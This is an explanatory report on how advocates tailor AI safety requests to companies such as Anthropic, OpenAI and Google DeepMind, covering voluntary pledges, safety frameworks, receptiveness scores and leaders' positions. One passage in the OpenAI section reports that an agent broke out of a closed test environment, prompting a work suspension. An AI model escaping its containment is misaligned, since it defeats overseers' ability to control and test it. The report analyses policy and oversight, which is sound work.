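# Tailoring safety commitments to individual AI companies and their leaders

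## What AI companies promise, and who asks them to

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have made public promises about safety, such as testing new models before release and stopping work on a model whose dangers they cannot control. They made many of these promises at the request of governments, campaign groups or their own staff. Those making the requests often adapt them to each company because they think its leaders will more readily agree to something that fits what they already say about themselves. Other advocates prefer to hold every company to the same standard.

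One campaign made the same request of several companies in turn. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who had worked in AI safety research, began a hunger strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Waite (2025) reported in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* that Trazzi's one demand was for DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would stop developing "frontier" models, the most capable ones, if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. Trazzi said he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis "might actually do". According to Stop The AI Race (2026), the group that then took the demand to San Francisco, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to such a pause. The organizers credited public pressure for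 his answer, but a remark made four months after the strike is weak evidence of that.

Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on March 21, 2026. The organizers made the same demand of all three chief executives, but their announcement gave different reasons for different companies. They cited a remark at Davos by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that he would "figure something out" if he and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were the only two in the race. For OpenAI, they cited the company's charter, which they paraphrased as a promise to stop competing if another lab is closer to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). They cited nothing comparable for Elon Musk's xAI. At a London march in February, another campaign group, PauseAI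 (2026), had already cited Hassabis's support in principle for a pause when it called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow him.

A *commitment*, or pledge, is a company's stated promise to do or refrain from something, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A *request* is the specific commitment that an advocate asks a company to make. *Tailoring* means varying the content, wording, messenger or timing of a request from one company to another. The marchers tailored the wording and left the content alone. Content can differ as well. While Trazzi sat outside DeepMind, Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic with demands of his own, which The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) lists: that the company stop endangering lives through AI development, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and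 that Amodei explain by what right he risks other people's lives. (Two men choosing separately what to ask for are not quite one advocate tailoring a request, but the contrast in content is the same.)

Trazzi's demand was also for a *conditional commitment*, a promise that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Stop The AI Race had stated the condition in an earlier announcement of the march: every other lab in the world must credibly stop, with independent auditors checking. An executive can accept this without changing anything immediately, but the promise will never take effect unless the rivals stop. The precision of the demand won over at least one marcher, Sloan (2026), who praised its "elegance" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* and wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

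### Four kinds of commitment

AI companies make four kinds of commitment, which differ in who can change them afterward and who can act if the company breaks them. Much of a commitment's value to the person who asked for it depends on these differences.

A *safety framework* is a company's published rules for testing its strongest models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. The company writes these rules and can change them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such documents and found provisions for later updates in all of them. Enforcement is also mostly internal. A board or safety committee may be able to delay a release, but unless a law provides otherwise, an outsider who thinks the company has broken its own rules can do little except say so in public.

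A *joint pledge to governments* is a single text that several companies accept together, usually at an official event. No company can change the text alone, but each decides how to carry it out, and the governments have no penalty for companies that break it. Their legislators can still accuse a company of breaking it. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter from PauseAI alleging that Google DeepMind had broken such a pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

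A promise in a *contract or corporate charter* is harder to drop. Changing a contract normally takes the consent of both parties, and either can go to court over a breach. The terms depend on each side's bargaining power, and negotiations can turn hostile. MINT Research (2026) describes a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic in early 2026. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's representatives that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. On March 3, the government finalized a formal designation of Anthropic as a threat. The next day, a Pentagon official was still emailing the company about contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

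A corporate charter, in the legal sense, is the founding document a company files with a state. Directors and shareholders can usually amend it together, and shareholders can sue over it. The OpenAI charter that the marchers cited is a statement of principles the company published in 2018, so it is closer to a safety framework than to a legal charter.

The remaining kind is a *published policy that a law requires*. California's SB 53 (AGORA's copy of the act, 2025) requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The company still chooses most of the content and can change it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First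 AI Safety Act*. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to commission outside audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). If an advocate persuades a company to add a sentence about catastrophic risk to its framework, California's attorney general may therefore be able to sue the company for not complying with it.

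### The White House and Seoul pledges

The Biden White House obtained the first large joint pledge. In May 2023 the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven companies signed in July, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) records, bringing the total to sixteen.

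The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight promises by the signatories. The two on safety are to have people inside and outside the company attack new models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies. The two on security are to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The four on trust are to give users ways to tell whether audio or images came from AI, report publicly on what each model can and cannot do, research social harms such as discrimination, and develop AI systems for problems such as climate change and cancer.

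Where the promises mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the company's own best existing one. A company well behind its rivals therefore still had to test its next flagship model, but the promises did not cover models that people were already using. Companies could add their own promises to this common minimum, which left some room for tailoring. The signatories intended the arrangement to last until regulation on substantially the same subjects came into force.

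On May 21, 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories. Nine had already signed commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. By METR's count, four more companies joined later.

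The Seoul signatories reaffirmed most of the White House list and made a more demanding commitment that each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It must explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot. It must also assign staff and resources to this work and report publicly on its progress, except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Companies can revise their approach later if they publicly explain why.

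Under the text, each company was to define its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The Seoul request therefore took the same form for every company, and the signatories tailored the commitments themselves.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a later joint pledge on a different subject, made at India's AI summit in February 2026. Leading frontier companies and Indian firms endorsed two voluntary commitments. Under the first, signatories work together on evidence about how people use AI, to support policymaking, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. A company can do this without limiting what it builds.

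### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks rest on an if-then rule. If a test shows that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The rule on biological weapons in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example.

The *capability threshold* comes first. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with basic relevant technical training) create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to be "counterfactual," which OpenAI judges by comparing it with what the same novice could do using the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year prevents the company from comparing each new model with its slightly weaker predecessor and finding little added danger every time.

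OpenAI then *tests* the model. Nobody can ethically check whether a novice with a chatbot would succeed in making a weapon, so OpenAI uses proxies, such as automated evaluations of whether the model can troubleshoot the laboratory steps involved. A model that scores high enough may go on to slower checks, such as attacks by human experts or outside laboratory studies. METR notes that OpenAI had already found that its deep research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before the company applied safeguards.

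A High rating triggers the *required safeguard*. OpenAI must have protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model, and suitable security while it develops it. These protections include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for users who keep trying. The next level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could fully engineer a biological threat without human intervention. At that level OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

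OpenAI's own people decide what counts as "meaningful" help and when they have minimized a risk "sufficiently", so an advocate who wants a firmer promise might reasonably start with those words. Other companies set different thresholds. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's corresponding threshold was whether a model could *significantly* help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons, and it also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores. Of the twelve frameworks, nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting a model's development.

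### Who makes the requests

Officials obtained the White House and Seoul signatures, and they have leverage that campaigners lack, since a company that refuses them may get a law instead. Nonprofits have to apply pressure in other ways. The Midas Project, a small campaign group, asked the startup Cognition, maker of an autonomous coding agent, to publish a safety policy like those larger developers already had. When Cognition didn't answer its emails, the group turned to a petition and social media. Its founder took the method from animal welfare campaigns, which had persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

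Employees can ask their own companies for commitments, but their largest recent appeal was to the US government. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked it to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have voted at annual meetings on resolutions asking for reports on AI and misinformation. Large customers can write their requests into purchase contracts.

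Graders rarely ask AI companies for anything outright, but publishing their criteria has the effect of asking every company for the same things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from risk management in other industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades and includes a survey of their practices, with sixteen questions on whistleblowing policy alone. Any company that wants a better mark can see from the criteria what to add.

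## Estimating whether a company will agree

Before wording a request, an advocate needs some idea of the company's *receptiveness*, which is how likely it is to agree, judged from its past responses, structure and leadership. Sociologists and management researchers have measured receptiveness in large American firms as part of their work on *private politics*, which means trying to change a company's practices by acting on it directly instead of through government. Their measures need some adapting for AI companies, which have received far fewer requests.

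### A score from past responses

*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009, chosen at random from those that had appeared in the Fortune 500 during that time. It measured how receptive each firm was by its responses to shareholder proposals on social issues. These are written requests that investors put to a company's annual meeting, and anyone who had held $2,000 of its stock for a year could submit one. The votes seldom force a firm to act, so a firm that granted a request had nearly always chosen to. Of 1,181 proposals that Fortune 250 companies received between 2006 and 2014, four won a majority, and even a majority almost never binds the directors.

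Companies have three ways to respond, and proposals about environmental risk produced examples of each at a time when the rules allowed firms to exclude such proposals. In 2003 Gillette agreed to what the investors wanted, and they withdrew the proposal. General Electric, in 1998, let its shareholders vote. Mead Corporation went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in 2001 and won permission to keep the proposal off the ballot. McDonnell and her coauthors counted these responses as receptive, neutral and resistant, and combined a firm's responses in a given year into one score. If P is the number of requests the firm accepted, N the number it contested and V the number it received, the score is:

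- (P² − PN) / V² if P is greater than N
- 0 if P and N are equal
- (PN − N²) / V² if N is greater than P

The score ranges from −1, for a company that contested every request, to 1, for a company that accepted every request. It equals acceptances minus contests, as a share of all requests, multiplied by the share of whichever of the two was more common. A company that accepts 4 of 10 requests, contests 1 and lets the other 5 go to a vote scores 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. A company that accepts 1 of 10 and contests 6 scores −0.5 × 0.6, or −0.30. A company that ignores most requests therefore scores close to zero.

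The average firm received less than one proposal every two years, so in many years there was nothing to score. In those years the researchers carried over the firm's last score, reasoning that activists keep treating a firm as resistant until it shows otherwise. Their results held up when they instead entered zero for the years without proposals or dropped those years.

In this sample, a company's general reputation would have been a poor guide to how receptive it was. McDonnell and colleagues sorted the yearly observations into resistant, neutral and receptive, and found no significant difference between the groups in how an outside rating firm scored the companies' social responsibility.

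### How pressure changes a company

A score of this kind describes a company's past, and companies change. The 2015 study mainly examined whether pressure makes them more or less receptive. Its hypothesis was that firms under repeated pressure set up ways of defending their image, which later made them easier to influence. The researchers looked at two such defenses, an annual report on social responsibility and a board committee responsible for social issues.

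The first step used event-history models, which estimate the chance that a firm will do something in a given year if it has not done it before. Each additional boycott or shareholder proposal in the previous year raised the odds of a first report by about 16 percent and the odds of a new committee by about 26 percent. The estimate for reports is less certain, since it is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only on a one-sided test. Firms were not simply granting investors' requests. Investors filed 194 proposals asking for a report or a fuller one, but only three companies issued their first report in the year after receiving such a proposal.

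For the second step, they matched each firm that adopted a report or committee with one that did not but that, according to the event-history models, had been about equally likely to adopt in the same year. They then measured how much each firm's receptiveness changed from the year before adoption to the year after, and subtracted the matched firms' change from the adopters' (a *difference-in-differences* estimate). The gap was 0.232 for reports (77 pairs), 0.261 for committees (44 pairs) and 0.232 for all 121 pairs together. The gap was still 0.212 four years after adoption.

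This is a large difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where the average score was 0.18. But the matched firms' receptiveness fell by about 0.15 over the same period, so the adopters' own scores rose by only about 0.09. Reports and committees may have done as much to prevent a decline in receptiveness as to increase it. Matching also accounts only for differences that the researchers measured. A new chief executive who favored both committees and compromise would produce the same pattern. A general shift toward social responsibility is unlikely to explain the result, because the adopters' social responsibility ratings did not improve relative to the matched firms'.

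Pressure alone seems to have done little. The number of challenges a firm had faced in the previous year was almost unrelated to its receptiveness (a correlation of −0.01), and resistant firms attracted the most boycotts and proposals. Receptiveness increased in firms that had responded by creating structures such as a social responsibility report or a board committee. King suggested a possible reason in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015). A social responsibility report often runs to 200 or 300 pages of figures that activists care about, so the company has to hire people who understand them, in many cases former activists. Those people then argue for the cause from inside. The researchers give Nike as an example. It resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999, and added both a report and a board committee in 2001.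 At the time of the study, it had agreed to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had submitted in twenty years.

For an AI company, the nearest equivalents are probably a safety framework and a board committee on safety. An advocate can check whether these exist and, more usefully, whether the company has someone whose job is to deal with people who ask about them. California law requires all the large American developers to publish a framework, so having one no longer distinguishes them from each other. It still distinguishes them from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had published none when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. McDonnell and colleagues foresaw a similar problem, noting that once such measures become common, firms may adopt them to imitate others.

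### One executive is not the company

Researchers call the features of a firm that make it a more or less promising target for activists its *corporate opportunity structure*. In *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure*, Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) examined whether the chief executive's politics are one of these features. They studied the formation of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender employee groups at major companies between 1985 and 2004, when people generally thought it risky to join one. Using political donations to measure ideology, they found that employees were more likely to form a group under a liberal chief executive. The association was stronger when the chief executive had more power, when the workplace was more conservative and when the movement was young. They argue that employees take the chief executive's politics as a signal of whether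 activism is worth the risk.

That evidence concerns who dares to ask, while *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism* (Gupta and Briscoe, 2020) examines how companies respond. It covers 558 protests against Fortune 500 firms between 2001 and 2015, and measures the politics of each firm's whole workforce, again from donations. Firms with liberal-leaning workforces conceded more often, even after controlling for whether the protesters' cause was liberal or conservative. The workforce's politics mattered more when employees worked close to headquarters. Briscoe's explanation, in *Companies' political leanings influence engagement with activists* (2019), is that an executive deciding how to answer an activist works alongside the employees and "has to walk down the hall and face them".

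A single leader's views may not predict whether a company will agree. *When ideologies align* (McKean and King, 2024), a study from Northwestern University, tested which companies joined public campaigns for progressive causes. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Drives Corporate Activism?* (2025), the study covered 1,328 public companies and four letters from 2016 and 2017, on transgender people's use of restrooms, the Paris climate agreement, President Trump's travel ban and the protection of immigrants who arrived as children. Only 118 of the companies signed any of the letters. The ideology of the chief executive, the top management team or the employees did not predict signing on its own. Companies were more likely to sign, by 14 percent, only when top managers and employees both leaned progressive. A liberal chief executive with liberal employees was not enough if the rest of the top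 team did not share their politics.

If the 14 percent is a relative increase, it raises the average company's chance of signing from about 9 in 100 to about 10 in 100, so even alignment is a weak predictor. Still, another study gives some support to the finding that agreement between groups matters more than any one group's views. In *When employees matter*, Selling and de Bakker (2025) found that firms were more likely to endorse the Equality Act, a US bill against discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity, if they had both an LGBTQ employee group and a liberal workforce.

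The studies can all be right because they measured different things. A sympathetic chief executive may encourage employees to speak up, and employees may make it harder for managers to refuse. But a company's formal agreement usually needs approval from several people, any of whom could delay it. An advocate who has one executive's support should therefore treat it as a starting point, and find out what the other senior managers and the staff think before expecting the company to agree. Advocates should be especially cautious about public remarks. *What Drives CEO Activism And What CEO Activism Drives*, a dissertation on executives who take public stands, concludes that the issues most likely to draw attention to a chief executive may be the least likely to lead to action by the firm. When Demis Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to a conditional pause, he showed that someone senior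 would listen, but Google had still not promised anything.

AI leaders may deserve more weight than this. Founders run several of the leading companies, and a founder with voting control can overrule a reluctant management team. McKean and King adjusted for whether the chief executive was a founder, but that adjustment does not show whether ideology matters more when a founder is in charge. Briscoe and his coauthors did find a stronger signal from more powerful chief executives, though only for whether employees organized.

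AI companies also depend on researchers who are hard to replace, which probably gives staff more influence. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, found that the workforce's politics were more closely linked to a company's social responsibility record when the company relied heavily on its people. However, political donations would be a poor guide to opinions about AI risk, since those do not divide neatly between left and right. The share of each company's staff who have signed an open letter on AI risk would be more informative, though people who fear for their jobs may not sign.

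### Applying the score to AI companies

Shareholder proposals cannot provide a track record for most of the leading AI developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had no public shareholders between 2023 and 2025. An advocate instead needs a request similar to their own that someone has made to all the companies several times, with a public record of the replies. The closest example is the survey that the Future of Life Institute sends to the companies in its AI Safety Index.

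For the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute sent 85 questions to six companies. xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. In July 2025, the institute had answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu but none from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind or Meta. Five of eight companies responded for the December 2025 edition, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Meta was the only American company that did not. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute emailed 35 questions on April 20 and received answers from five of nine companies. Meta answered for the first time, but xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, did not.

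No company tried to stop the survey, so it seems fair to count every failure to answer as neutral. N is then zero, and the score becomes the square of the share of surveys the company answered. A dash in the table marks an edition that did not include the company.

| Company | Dec. 2024 | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
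| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.56 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.56 |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Meta | No | No | No | Yes | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No | 0 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No | 0 |

These scores are sensitive to small changes. If xAI had answered one more email, it would have scored 1.00. OpenAI's score drops to 0.38 if the advocate counts its refusal in 2024 as contesting the request. Adding up four editions also hides trends. Scored year by year, as in the original study, xAI fell from 1 in 2025 to 0 in 2026, while Meta rose from 0 to 1. An advocate writing to both companies today should expect a better reception at Meta than the last column suggests, and a worse one at xAI. However, a single missed survey could also mean that the person who used to handle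 it had left.

Whether a company agrees also depends on who is asking. Stanford researchers and their colleagues ask AI developers to file reports for an index of how open companies are about their models. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies they contacted agreed in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Anthropic prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025, the year it first answered the Future of Life Institute. Meta filed with Stanford in 2025 but answered neither of the institute's safety surveys that year, while xAI answered both surveys and did not file with Stanford. Using a company's response to one organization to predict its response to the other would have given the wrong answer for all three.

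Companies also had an incentive to answer the safety survey that most advocates cannot offer. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it did not engage with the survey, and participation still counted toward grades in 2026. Answering mainly requires some staff time and a willingness to risk embarrassment. A company can complete all 35 questions without delaying a model. Four American companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The institute's index for that year lists all four as having weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Answering the survey is therefore reasonable evidence that a company will reply to a letter or publish a policy it already follows, but very little evidence that it would accept a limit on what it builds.

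Evidence on more demanding requests is harder to find because companies can turn them down in private. The lists of White House and Seoul signatories name only the companies that agreed, so they don't show whether officials approached other companies and failed, or softened the text until everyone could accept it. A score based on such lists will usually be too high. The formula also doesn't account for a company that says it will stop if everyone else does. The cautious choice is to count that answer as neutral until the company itself has made the promise.

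An advocate can fill some of these gaps by asking other groups what they requested and how the company responded, including when the requests went nowhere. It helps to record who asked, when, and what the company would have had to give up. An advocate who wants a company to delay a release can then look at how it responded the last time someone asked it to give something up, rather than at the surveys it answered. Many companies will have only one or two such cases, or none, so the estimate should be a wide range. A low estimate may also change over time, given McDonnell and colleagues' results on reports and committees.

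## What the leading AI companies and their leaders say they want

An advocate who knows roughly how receptive a company is still has to find out what its leaders want. That became easier in 2026, when several leaders published long statements about the dangers of AI and who should prevent them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares five of these statements from two weeks in July and finds two rival fears behind them. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worried that a few gatekeepers would control AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the employees who signed that month's letter on slowing development, worried that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to accommodate both concerns.

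If an advocate asked companies to keep the weights of their strongest models private, Amodei would therefore see the request as a safeguard, while Zuckerberg would see it as the danger to guard against.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders see the company as an example for the rest of the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top": Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to copy it. Amodei asks recruits who join because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says the method works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that being there speeds up the whole field. Anthropic can therefore readily justify agreeing to a practice that rivals might copy, but it can just as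 easily justify refusing one that would make it lose its lead.

Amodei's proposals for regulation became more demanding during the year. In 2025, Anthropic mainly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

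His November 30 outline for legislation came as Democrats prepared to take over both houses of Congress in January, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarizes its five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks of a model from the start of its training or internal use, not just before its release.
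- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do.
- A company would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures.

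Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. But he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. An advocate at Anthropic will do better to ask for a slower pace than for a stop, even where the two would require nearly the same thing in practice.

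Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it gives executives a counterexample to the fear that investors will punish any delay.

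Anthropic gained those investors in autumn 2026, when it sold shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In 2023 it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave them the power to choose a majority of the board. An advocate should therefore consider writing to the trustees as well as to Amodei.

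The widest gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct concerns speed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier while Amodei called for a slowdown. The report followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given the evaluators unusual access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. (Earlier in the year Anthropic had also weakened its own promise to pause.)

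Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was preparing to use that lead to sell shares. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf argues, the industry should not police itself. The November outline partly answers this objection because it would give the power to an agency. Until Congress acts, Anthropic sets its own pace and decides what outsiders may publish about it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several organizations monitor, among other things, how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power. An advocate could ask Anthropic to settle in advance which findings the evaluators may publish.

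### OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders describe their purpose as giving as many people as possible access to AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He writes that AI companies should not make the key decisions about AI alone, and expects periods when developers must work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

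Under the principle of adaptability, Altman reserves the right to change OpenAI's positions as the company learns more. As an example, he says its early worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, proved misplaced. OpenAI may give a similar answer to a campaigner who quotes its 2018 charter, saying that it has since learned better. But Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, so a campaigner can ask for dated public notice of each change.

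The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, campaigners who had opposed the restructuring quoted the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity and not "the private gain of any person". They argued that any wish to build the technology must come second to that purpose. Advocates can cite the articles to the foundation's directors. Day to day, however, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, an arrangement the Future of Life Institute has advised the company to end.

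Altman prefers international regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he proposed a US-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. The forum would certify companies and countries, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), want an international body that could slow frontier development "when needed". But they also expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and the first goal they set for OpenAI is to build such a researcher. They argue that alignment is a hard research problem and people will need AI's help to solve it. That may be right, but a company that holds this view will resist any request to leave research automation until last.

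On November 30, hours after Amodei published his outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits on superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to preserve human freedom, which fits the company's account of itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan, in which AI developers would agree on how capable their systems may become relative to people and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

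OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that comes next, its *loss* on that word is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words each time. Stronger models score lower, so a limit would set a minimum score that every company had to stay at or above until it could better understand and monitor its models.

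Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Parekh contrasts this with Amodei's plan, in which an agency could stop a training run. In September, Constantin reports, OpenAI voluntarily suspended work on its strongest models after an agent broke out of a closed test environment, at what the company called "a real competitive cost". Advocates could cite that decision as a precedent when asking for a promise to stop work after specific kinds of incident.

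Anthropic's chief science officer replied within a week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, when a model has learned only to predict text. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much stronger system by shifting effort to the later stage.

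His objections concern how to measure capability. The two companies' positions on whether to have limits are close enough that an advocate can ask both for the same missing details: an initial numerical limit, a second measure that covers reinforcement learning, and an outside party to check the results.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind tends to treat safety as a scientific problem. In April 2025, its staff published a research plan that, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. The plan proposes that the company release a model only after making a structured argument that it is safe. The argument could be that the model is unable to do serious harm, or that the company's controls would catch any attempt.

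Demis Hassabis took a similar approach to regulation when he proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on July 14, 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that American brokers fund and a federal agency oversees. The body would test models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but testing could later become a condition of selling the most powerful systems.

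The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman called the plan "thoughtful", Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Critics warned that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to pass such reviews, while startups and open-source developers did not. Praise is easy to give to a proposal that doesn't bind anyone yet, but it does suggest that a request for outside testing before release needs little tailoring for these companies.

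Hassabis cannot commit Google on his own. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind. Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet and Google, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. An advocate who gets a promise from Hassabis should ask whether Pichai has approved it.

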